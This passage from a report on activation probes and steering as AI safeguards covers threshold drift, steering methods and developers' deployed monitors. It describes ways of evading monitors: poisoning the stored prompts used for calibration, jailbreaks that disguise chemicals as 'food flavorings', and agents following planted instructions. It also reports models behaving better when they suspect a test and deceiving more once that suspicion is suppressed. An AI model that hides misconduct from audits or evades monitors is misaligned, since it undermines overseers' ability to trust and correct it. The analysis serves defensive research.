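After a model update, a probe can still rank prompts as well as before but become unusable because it flags too many harmless ones. Suppose its scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but the same threshold now flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

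Shire and Kim (2026) found something close to this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept those thresholds through 16 updates of public models. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so Duan's criteria would not have detected a problem. The false positive rate fell by at least half in one comparison and at least doubled in ten. Eight of those ten were in the first of two batches, but the batches differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the reason is unclear.

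In a cascade, this kind of failure would mainly raise computing costs. If the probe sends 15% of requests to the text classifier instead of 1%, the classifier does fifteen times as much work. If the probe blocks requests by itself, the same increase means that 10 million harmless requests lead to 1.5 million refusals instead of 100,000.

A simple repair is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and move the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceed. In the first batch, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Realignment alone was less reliable. With one of the two fitting methods that Shire and Kim tried, the false positive rate stayed off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. A developer that uses Duan's repair should therefore also reset the threshold.

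The stored prompts then need protection from tampering. An attacker who gets ten well-chosen harmful prompts into a set of 1,000 can fill the top 1% and raise the threshold to those prompts' scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### The same model on different machines

Activations can vary slightly even when the model stays the same. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the total, and the order depends partly on how many requests a processor handles together (the batch size). In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three open models to recognise spam or favourable film reviews, then varied the batch size and numerical precision.

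The accuracy of probes that read the end of a prompt never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, and only about one in 1,300 of their verdicts changed.

The results for generated text were less stable. At the 20th generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between two runs, although overall accuracy changed by only 0.31 points because gains and losses mostly cancelled. The verdicts nearly always changed because the runs had generated different text: 12.9% changed when the tokens differed, compared with 0.15% when they were the same. A rounding error can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens comes next, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size led to a different 20th token in a quarter of cases.

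A probe may be right to give a different verdict when the model gives a different answer. But this makes flagged conversations harder to investigate, because an engineer who reruns one may get another answer and no alarm. Khatri recommends using software whose results don't depend on batch size, or running the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions before probing it. The second option requires an extra forward pass, so it suits investigations better than live monitoring. Khatri also expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these, because they have harder cases to judge and must keep false alarms rare.

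### How many examples a probe needs

Probes also fail when the requests change, as the linear probe in the Gemini study did when attacks appeared in long prompts. A developer can add training examples, and usually has a language model write them. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, varied the number of such examples from 10 to 590. Four language models wrote them, and the main probes read Gemma 3 27B. These are the results when the writing models received a description of the conversations the probe would face:

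| What the probe detects | AUROC lost with 80 examples instead of 590 | Examples needed before gains level off |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.007 to 0.024 | 110 to 170 |
| Replies that could harm a person | 0.013 to 0.055 | 110 to 350 |
| Whether a reply follows the instruction | 0.076 to 0.208 | 350 to more than 590 |

The largest loss took an instruction probe from a good AUROC of 0.932 to a poor 0.724.

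Within a single kind of conversation, instruction following was about as easy for a probe to learn as the other two properties. For all three, a probe typically made half of its possible improvement with 7 to 11 generated examples. But probes for instruction following transferred less well to other kinds of conversation than probes for high-stakes conversations did. When trained on one kind and tested on the others, they had a median AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for high-stakes probes. For instance, examples of a model refusing a harmless question do little to help a probe recognise an answer based on the wrong document.

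Checkervarty turns this into a rough budgeting rule:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds of conversation, T is the AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on another, and R is how many times more examples the mixture needs than a single kind. The rule predicts an R of 3 for six kinds with a T of 0.80, and about 1.1 for four kinds with a T of 0.98. The measured values were 6.3 and 1.3, so the rule correctly predicts which probe needs more data but can be off by a factor of two or more.

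None of this means that 80 examples are enough for a product. DeepMind used about 3,200 and Anthropic about 70,000, and both needed very low false positive rates. Setting a threshold needs data too. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases, m, for 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most α:

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

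This comes to 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Even with that many cases, the developer has to set the threshold at the highest score in the sample, so the probe may catch very little.

### Whether activations help to monitor agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files or filling in web forms. A monitor can predict much of what the agent will do next from the visible history alone (the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and the results). Gao tested whether activations improve the prediction.

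Activations can't add information to the text the model has read, but they may make that information easier to use. Gao compared monitors with and without activations in four settings, using thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, text only | AUROC, text and activations | Caught, text only | Caught, text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% |
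| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output | 0.786 | 0.799 | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations clearly helped in the first two settings, but neither involves an agent. The largest gain was for high-stakes prompts, where activations were compared with the weakest alternative, a classifier based on word patterns. In the other three settings, the text monitor could also use forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters.

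In the tests with planted instructions, adding activations to the monitor brought no demonstrable gain. At a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the monitors with and without activations caught the same 22 of 38 cases, and both raised false alarms on 20% of harmless cases. Another version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual runs but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold. For the browser agent, the improvement in AUROC was small enough to be due to chance. Gao set no threshold for that agent because the 23 harmless cases available were too few to set one for a false positive rate of 5% or even 10%.

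False alarms also build up over an agent's steps, as they do over a long prompt. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one.

Results from other work are mixed. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses probes to stop failing agents early. In one shopping task, reading activations saved 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for simple signs in the agent's behaviour. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), probes were only slightly better than a simple word-based classifier at tracking file locks during an agent's work, with balanced accuracies of 0.79 and 0.77. Activations can thus beat crude text features, but there is little evidence yet that they add to what a capable text monitor can already predict about an agent's actions.

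Probes may still be worth using because they need little computation. On planted instructions, a probe using only activations did about as well as the text monitor, which uses a much larger language model. Gao found no measurable delay from saving the activations when the model handled one request at a time.

### What upkeep would cost

Probes that detect harmful prompts should be easy to retrain. A request for a weapon is harmful whichever model receives it, so the developer can keep its labelled prompts, run the new model once on each and train a new probe. Running 3,200 prompts takes negligible computing for a company that serves millions of requests, so a developer that has kept its labels hardly needs realignment.

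Probes that judge a model's own answers or predict its behaviour cost more to maintain, because an updated model writes different answers that someone has to label. They may also degrade faster. In 12 of Duan's comparisons, probes on responses lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. Monitors for deception or misbehaving agents are therefore likely to need the most upkeep.

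Testing probably costs more than training. Anthropic's red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on its newer classifiers, about a year's work for one person. Repeating that for every release would be expensive, but resetting a threshold and rerunning stored attacks could be automated. How much testing an update needs depends on how much it changes the probe's behaviour. The published figures come from models much smaller than frontier models. Duan's models have about 2 and 7 billion parameters, Khatri's have 4 to 8 billion, Checkervarty's have at most 27 billion, and the agents in Gao's tests have 7 billion.

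Probes on a frontier model could hold up better or worse than they did in Duan's tests. A major release may involve far more training than Duan's fine-tunes, or be a new model altogether. But Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission which found that updating a finished chat model moved a probe's threshold less than turning a raw model into a chat model did. Google and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how their own probes' error rates changed between releases.

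The work of maintaining probes is unlikely to stop a large developer with a few main models from using them. It would be a bigger burden for a company that fine-tunes hundreds of versions for different customers, or for a supplier such as Goodfire that wanted to sell one monitor to several developers, because each version needs its own check. Duan trained a predictor to pick out the probes most likely to fail. When there was time to check only 30% of the probes, choosing them with the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the serious failures than simpler methods did.

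## Tests of steering as a safeguard

Steering changes a model's answer, so it might replace a harmful answer with a harmless one, whereas a probe can only flag the problem. Researchers can now steer open models towards hundreds of concepts, and one method makes models much harder to persuade to drop their usual character. But plain instructions often work at least as well as steering, and no developer appears to have disclosed using steering as a permanent safeguard in a product.

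### Finding a direction and adding it

Researchers usually find a steering direction from contrasting prompts. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) start with 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and ask a model for its thoughts on each. In half the prompts, they also tell the model to answer as someone afraid of marriage. They save each layer's activations at one token of every prompt and look for the direction that separates the two halves.

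The simplest way to get that direction is to subtract one group's average from the other's. Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (2, 1) with the instruction and (1.4, 0.2) without it. The difference is v = (0.6, 0.8). When the model later answers a new question without the instruction, the researchers replace its activations x with

x' = x + αv

where α is the strength. If x is (1, 0.5) and α is 2, then x' is (2.2, 2.1). The later layers work from the changed numbers, and the answer should read as if its writer dreaded marriage. A negative α pushes the other way. In practice researchers often steer at many layers, with a separate direction for each, and they have to find a suitable α for each concept and model. If it is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the text falls apart.

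### Setting a limit instead

Adding αv moves all activations by the same amount, including those that needed no correction. Activation capping changes only the ones beyond a limit. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use this formula:

x' = x − v · min(x·v − τ, 0)

Here x·v measures how far x lies along v (which must have length 1), and τ is the limit. With the same v and a τ of 1.5, the activations (1, 0.5) have an x·v of 1, which is 0.5 below the limit. The formula adds 0.5v, giving (1.3, 0.9) and raising x·v to 1.5. The activations (2, 1) already have an x·v of 2, so the formula leaves them unchanged. Although it is called a cap, the formula sets a minimum for x·v. Replacing min with max would make it set a maximum instead.

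### The 512 concepts in *Science*

*Toward Universal Steering and Monitoring of AI Models* (*Science*, February 2026) used a more elaborate method to find v. The researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, places, experts and personas. Examples in MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* include a fear of buttons, a fondness for Boston and the persona of Ada Lovelace.

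Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the paper, explain the method, called a Recursive Feature Machine. It first fits a flexible predictor, f, that estimates from the activations whether a prompt contains the concept. It then calculates how f's output would change if each activation changed slightly. These rates of change form a list, ∇f, for each of the n training prompts, and the method averages them into a matrix:

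M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

M shows which directions affect the prediction most. The method then refits f, giving more weight to differences along those directions, and repeats the cycle several times. The most influential direction in the final M (its top eigenvector) becomes v. If f depended only on the first of two activations, v would be (1, 0).

The same directions can be used for monitoring. In *Aggregate and conquer*, detectors that read Llama 3.1 8B's activations were 93.8% accurate at spotting made-up answers in one test, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o given only a written instruction. But ordinary logistic regression on the same layers reached 93.5%, so nearly all of the advantage came from reading activations using labelled examples rather than from the paper's new method. On a second set of hallucinations, the best detectors scored 68.4% and GPT-4o 66.9%, a difference well within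 the margin of error.

UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the finished study steered large open models, including Llama and DeepSeek. The researchers could find a concept in under a minute, using one graphics processor and fewer than 500 examples. Steering worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English, and it improved the models' translation of Python code into C++. The researchers also "observed that newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". That is encouraging for steering frontier models, but the team could not test closed models such as Claude.

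A follow-up that shares an author with the *Science* paper shows how much these results depend on details. The prompts for Llama 3.1 8B all end with the same four tokens, which announce that the assistant's turn is next. Davarmanesh and colleagues took the activations from different ones of these tokens and counted how many concepts they could then steer successfully:

| Concepts | First token | Third token, as in the *Science* paper | Token chosen by attention |
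|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The last column uses, at each layer, the token that draws most heavily on the added instruction. The team then also accounted for how strongly each prompt responded to the instruction, and used a similar test to choose which layers to steer. These two changes raised the success rate to about 95%.

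So on this small model the *Science* paper's choice of token steered about half of the concepts, and the rest had only looked impossible to steer. This also makes the finding about newer and larger models harder to interpret. If researchers use the same token for every model, they may partly be measuring how well that token suits each model. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) also report some evidence pointing the other way. When they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions during a maths question, the model could correct itself and return to the maths. They did not test whether it would resist steering towards harmful content.

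Even a 95% success rate would be little evidence of safety, because it measures how often the model's answers expressed the chosen fear or mood. A safeguard has to stop the model from giving harmful answers to people who are trying to get them, without making its other answers worse.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A developer that wants a model to behave differently can ask for this in the instructions the model receives before each conversation, or train the model further. Steering has to work better than these methods to be worth the effort.

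So far, steering a model through its internals mostly hasn't outperformed prompting or fine-tuning. In AxBench, a 2025 comparison on two small Gemma 2 models, prompting changed behaviour most effectively and fine-tuning came second, but methods that read activations were best at detecting concepts. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with an open model, notes that sparse autoencoders were among the least effective steering methods in AxBench. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that ranking and argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

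*Mind the Coherence Gap* reports a smaller test of Autosteer, a steering tool from Goodfire. The test used 30 prompts for each of ten goals on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and another AI model scored the answers. Simple instructions produced the desired behaviour without making the answers less coherent. Autosteer alone had a weaker effect and lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Combining instructions with Autosteer worked better than Autosteer alone.

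The results of steering also vary a lot from case to case. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes steering as effective on average, but says the size of its effect varies widely. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five popular methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and a poor combination could badly disturb behaviours nobody meant to change. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked for one kind of harm will work for another.

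These comparisons are somewhat unfair to steering as a safeguard, because they mainly measure how well a model does what the experimenter wants. Few of them test which method holds up best under attack, which is more relevant to a safeguard. An attacker can write a prompt that gets a model to ignore its instructions, but can't use text to remove a step that the developer's servers perform on the activations. Steering can still fail, because the attacker's text also affects the activations. Fine-tuning is a strong alternative here too. In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to repair the model, and a repaired model needs no intervention while it runs.

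### Keeping a model in character

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues, including Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for personality traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. A researcher describes the trait in ordinary language, and an automated procedure collects answers with and without it and subtracts one set's average activations from the other's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting the vector while the model runs can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Researchers can also use the vectors to watch for such unwanted changes. Chen and colleagues proposed steering during training too, to prevent them. That could spare customers the side effects of live steering, but it would be a training method rather than internal-state control.

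Lu and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a direction that represents a model's normal role as a helpful assistant. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer 1,200 prompts as each. This direction, the Assistant Axis, is the average activation during ordinary answers minus the average during role-play. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After it was steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo.

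Models also drifted along the axis during long conversations. They stayed close to their normal state when simulated users asked for help with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The further a model had moved, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

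The researchers then capped activations along the axis, at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the capped models on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on four tests of general ability, which covered instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved the scores slightly. In one replayed conversation, the uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

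This result is the best evidence that steering could work as a safeguard, but a 60% reduction still leaves many harmful answers. Without the cap, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% cut to rates in that range leaves 26% to 35%, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked without a jailbreak. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the best layers and limit for the cap, which probably makes the reduction look slightly larger than it is, and nobody tried to write jailbreaks that would defeat the cap. They compared the capped model only with an unprotected one, so the tests don't show whether a safety instruction or some extra training would have worked as well.

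The cap also affects models that have not drifted. The chosen limit is close to the average value for ordinary assistant answers, so roughly half of those answers would fall below it and be altered if the values are spread evenly around the average. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set in English did not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal state in some language lies below the English limit, the cap will keep altering good answers. If it lies far above the limit, the model could drift a long way before the cap takes effect.

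### Why a probe is easier to put into service

Steering takes little computation, since it only adds a list of numbers at some layers. Most of the work is checking for side effects, because the developer has to look for them in everything the model does.

Lu and colleagues' tests of general ability illustrate how hard it is to detect small losses. If a model answers 65% of their 1,400 general-knowledge questions correctly, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. Asking the same questions with and without the cap makes the comparison more precise, but a one-point loss could still go unnoticed. Over 10 million similar questions, that loss would mean 100,000 more wrong answers. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% would interfere with only a tenth as many requests.

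A developer can also test a probe on real traffic without customers noticing, as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment. But a shadow test of steering requires the model to write a second, steered answer to each request, which roughly doubles the cost of generating answers for the tested traffic. Someone then has to judge which answer is better. In a long conversation, comparing the two answers still isn't enough, because the user would have replied differently to the steered one. Lu and colleagues' replayed conversations have this weakness because they reuse the original user's messages.

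After each update to a model, the developer also has to find the steering direction again, choose the layers and strength, and repeat the tests for side effects. A steering direction that no longer fits may only make answers slightly worse, which is harder to notice than a probe with an outdated threshold, because the probe may raise too many alarms and the developer can count them. Anyone who gains control of the access a developer uses to strengthen a model's safeguards by steering can also use it to weaken them.

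As a compromise, a developer could steer a model only in conversations that a probe flags, which would confine the side effects to those conversations. But if the probe has found a request for help with a weapon, the developer can refuse it or send it to a text classifier, and both are easier to test than steering. Steering makes more sense where a refusal would do harm, such as in a conversation with someone in distress. Lu and colleagues found that steered models usually still engaged with the question but redirected it towards a harmless answer. If developers ever use steering in a product, they seem more likely to start with gradual drift in emotional conversations than with weapons or cyberattacks.

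### Disclosed use in products

Golden Gate Claude remains the best-known case of a developer letting the public use a steered model. Anthropic offered it in May 2024 and shut it down after 24 hours, according to *The Eiffel Tower Llama*. It demonstrated what features do and was not a safeguard. Goodfire later gave outside developers access to features of an open model through an online service, which it described in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. It had withdrawn the service by February 2026. The service was for research and building products, and customers would have had to design any safeguard themselves.

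Developers steer models when examining them before release, but the public record suggests that steering deployed models is still at the research stage. Neither Anthropic, Google DeepMind nor OpenAI appears to have said that it keeps steering switched on as a safeguard in a product. A company could be doing so without saying so, as with any method, but developers have been willing to publicise their use of probes. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, lists cascades that begin with a probe as deployed at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That same month, Lu and colleagues described getting activation capping ready for products as an open challenge. Three of the paper's five authors were Anthropic employees, so it seems unlikely that the company had already solved it.

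## What developers say they use, before release and in service

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both say they run probes on models that customers are using, and their clearest statements are about cyberattacks. Anthropic has also tried a probe-based monitor for weapons requests on real traffic, but it is less clear whether that monitor was later used to block anyone. Before release, Anthropic examines its models' internals as part of its alignment assessments and describes the results at length in its system cards. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which rarely disclose how often a live probe is wrong.

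### Google's probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues report the "successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini" and say that these probes look for cyberattacks. The statement doesn't include the versions of Gemini, a starting date or an explanation of what made the deployment successful.

The word "mitigation" suggests that the probes are used to intervene as well as to keep a log. In the study, a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure instead of letting Gemini continue its answer.

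The study covers only probes that read the user's prompt. Such a probe can stop an attack before Gemini writes anything, but it can't catch an answer that turns harmful halfway through. Kramár and colleagues call probes on the model's output an important future direction, so Google may not have had any in service when they wrote the paper.

In testing, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which is the closest figure we have to a live false positive rate. Some of the test prompts came from real users, with personal information removed, and the rest came from capability tests and synthetic data. If the probe in Gemini had the same error rate and blocked every request it flagged, Google would refuse about one in 143 ordinary prompts, and users would surely have complained. So Google probably uses a stricter threshold, a different probe or a second check.

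Google publishes much less than Anthropic when it releases a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasts Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, which mentions many tests without giving their results. Yet one of the plainest statements that probes are running in a product comes from a Google research paper. Anyone who read only release documents could easily underestimate how many developers use probes.

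### Anthropic's monitor for weapons requests

Anthropic's cascade of a probe and a text classifier is the best-documented monitor of this kind, but it's unclear from the documents whether it is in live use. Cunningham and colleagues write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", which sounds like live use, but their traffic figures come from the shadow deployment of December 2025. They define the 0.05% flag rate as the proportion of queries refused. A shadow system doesn't refuse anything, so the figure must be the share it would have refused. In its public summary, Anthropic estimates the cost "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", which suggests that the system wasn't running on that model.

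Anthropic probably ran the system in shadow mode for a month and then switched it on for Sonnet 4.5. Neither account includes a date for the switch or a statement that later models use the same design.

Anthropic's safety policy does not show whether the company uses probes either. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" for models that could help a novice make chemical or biological weapons. Those initial classifiers read only text, so Anthropic could remove every probe and still keep its promise if its text classifiers performed well enough. Writing the policy this way is sensible because it leaves engineers free to choose the best method.

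Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers. Attackers had got past its earlier system by telling Claude to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", or by scattering a harmful question through a codebase and asking Claude to reassemble it. A classifier that read only the answer could miss both. To give a useful answer, though, Claude has to work out what the question really means, and a probe may be able to detect this in its activations. The argument is plausible, but a disguised request may also produce activations unlike any the probe saw in training. (Such disguises cost the attacker something too. On a test of graduate-level science, some jailbreaks reduced the model's score from 74% to as little as 32%.)

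The most recent evidence about attacks on Anthropic's live classifiers comes from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. Anthropic reports that it ran bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September 2026. It then built an automated attacker and compared its results with the best human submission for each of eight questions on each of three generations of production classifiers. The automated attacker won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

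That result shows that the attacker did better than the bounty hunters, but not how much dangerous information it obtained, because even the best human attempt on a question may have obtained little. Anthropic also doesn't say which of the three generations, if any, included a probe. The comparison does show that red-teaming results can go out of date quickly. If software can now find better attacks in two days, the 1,700 hours of human attacks on the probe cascade are weaker evidence of its strength.

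### Anthropic's monitors for cyberattacks

Anthropic announced probes against cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Cyber Security News, six probes measure the model's activations while it writes its response. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was deploying them to flag potential misuse in real time, and was expanding its enforcement so that it could block malicious traffic.

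Neither article shows that a high probe score blocked a request on the first day. Cyber Security News says only that the new procedures "may include" real-time blocking. A probe could equally have alerted an investigator, who could suspend the account later. Either action goes beyond a shadow deployment because Anthropic acts on the probe's score, but only blocking changes the answer a user receives.

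Two months later Anthropic used probes to monitor Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners for defensive security work. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card, describes three categories of use that the probes monitor. Prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, have almost no innocent purpose. High-risk dual uses include developing exploits, which both attackers and professional testers need to take advantage of security flaws. The third category is other dual uses.

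It is less clear whether Anthropic uses probes on Claude Fable 5, a model for general customers. After redeploying it in 2026, Anthropic explained what its cyber classifiers are meant to do:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, authorised break-in tests | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
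| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis | Allow; any blocks are likely to be false positives |

Two of the newer classifiers have names that match categories from Mythos Preview, so they may have developed from the earlier probes. But Anthropic describes them as AI systems that accompany the model, which sounds more like separate text classifiers. They could also be cascades that use both probes and text classifiers. Anthropic doesn't say which, so Fable 5 is strong evidence that it monitors models in service, but weak evidence that it uses probes to do so.

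Anthropic is unusually open about how cautious Fable 5's classifiers are. The classifiers have a "safety margin", so they block requests that are probably harmless but don't look clearly safe, as a detector with a lowered threshold would. Anthropic says it made the margin larger than on earlier models but doesn't give the resulting false positive rate.

In an October 2026 help page for its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation on its generally available models. These interruptions are common enough that Anthropic lets qualifying security professionals apply to the program, which reduces the blocking. Verifying who is asking lets Anthropic distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal when both send exactly the same request, which it cannot do from the text or the model's activations.

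### OpenAI's two-stage filter

OpenAI also checks requests in two stages, although the available description doesn't mention activations. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a lightweight filter identifies topics where serious harm is possible, and a classifier that uses more compute runs only when the filter finds one. Their own probe checks for signs of an attempted jailbreak, whereas OpenAI's filter checks the subject of the request.

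A topic filter probably sends more harmless requests to a second check than a probe would, because a biology student's homework can be about a sensitive topic. But if few conversations are about sensitive topics, the filter already keeps most traffic away from the large classifier. A developer with a working text cascade therefore gains less by adding a probe than one that runs a large classifier on everything. OpenAI may have a good reason to keep its text cascade, or it may use probes without having said so.

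### Why developers rarely publish live error rates

A developer can learn how many false alarms a monitor raises by reviewing the exchanges it flags. At Anthropic's shadow rate of 0.05%, 10 million exchanges would produce 5,000 flags. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 14 hours. Harder cases would take longer, and privacy rules might limit what the reviewer could read, but this is little work for a large company.

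Missed attacks are far harder to count. Suppose 100 of the 10 million exchanges are harmful and the monitor misses ten of them. The missed attacks are then about one in a million of the exchanges that the monitor passed as harmless. The number of these that someone would have to review for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million

At ten seconds each, that would take over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A reviewer who found one missed attack would still know little about the false negative rate. Another AI model could do the reviewing, but it would probably miss some of the same attacks. Developers therefore estimate false negatives by attacking their own systems, and the estimate depends heavily on how good the attackers are.

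Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries that were flagged, so it doesn't show how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. Anthropic's summary instead treats it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are nearly the same if harmful requests are very rare, and in that case the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The figure comes from one company, for one month, and covers only weapons requests.

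Developers could disclose more without helping attackers much. They could publish the share of flags that reviewers found to be false, or the number of answers they blocked because of a probe. These figures would reveal little about how to evade detection, unlike a detailed list of missed attacks. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cyber jailbreaks would also help them disclose more. It has five levels, based on what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If other companies adopted the scale, they could compare their safeguards' failures while keeping the safeguards secret.

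### The test-awareness experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before release, developers use interpretability to find out how a model behaves rather than to stop a user. In an alignment assessment, they give the model opportunities to lie, cheat or sabotage and count how often it takes them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes stress tests in unusual and extreme scenarios.

A model that recognises a scenario as a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers can take this into account if the model writes down its suspicion, but if it doesn't, its activations may be the only sign of it.

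To deal with this problem, Anthropic's researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 away from the direction that separates a prompt about being tested from one about a real user. Nanda recounts that bad behaviour then rose from 0% to about 8%.

The 8% comes from scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with customers. The model's loss of suspicion also may not have caused the change. The two prompts differ in other ways, so the direction may include something else, such as general caution. Pushing activations outside their normal range can also make a model erratic.

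To test these alternatives, researchers can subtract random directions of the same length. If the rate stays near 0%, disturbance alone doesn't explain the rise. They can also repeat the experiment with many differently worded pairs of prompts, since an accident of wording is unlikely to affect them all in the same way. General caution is harder to rule out, but researchers could steer the model during ordinary tasks, where there is no test to suspect, and see whether it becomes careless there too.

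Despite these doubts, the experiment showed that Anthropic shouldn't take the original 0% at face value. A developer can conclude this without knowing whether the correct figure is 5% or 10%.

### What later system cards found

Anthropic has kept using this experiment. Its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 has sections on suppressing test awareness and on model diffing, which compares the internals of different versions of a model to find out what training changed. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppressing test awareness led to modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. In Opus 4.7, it increased deceptive behaviour by more than in any earlier model. Anthropic called that result moderately concerning but still released the model in April.

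The research grew more extensive with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model devotes about 32 of the alignment assessment's 91 pages to analysis of internals, including case studies of reckless actions and covered-up wrongdoing. Another part describes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Of the pre-release work, this most resembles monitoring in service because it reads activations in bulk. However, no customer is waiting for an answer, and researchers have time to investigate alarms.

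*Section 4a*, another part of the outside summary, reports the card's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the behavioural audit transcripts. Astral Codex Ten gives 8 to 17% for the same model. The two accounts may describe different sets of transcripts or different ways of measuring suspicion, so neither number is a general rate.

The size of this figure matters for how far the audit can be trusted. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and misbehaves at a rate r when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 29% of transcripts, the audit will find a rate of

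observed rate = (1 − 0.29) × r = 0.71r

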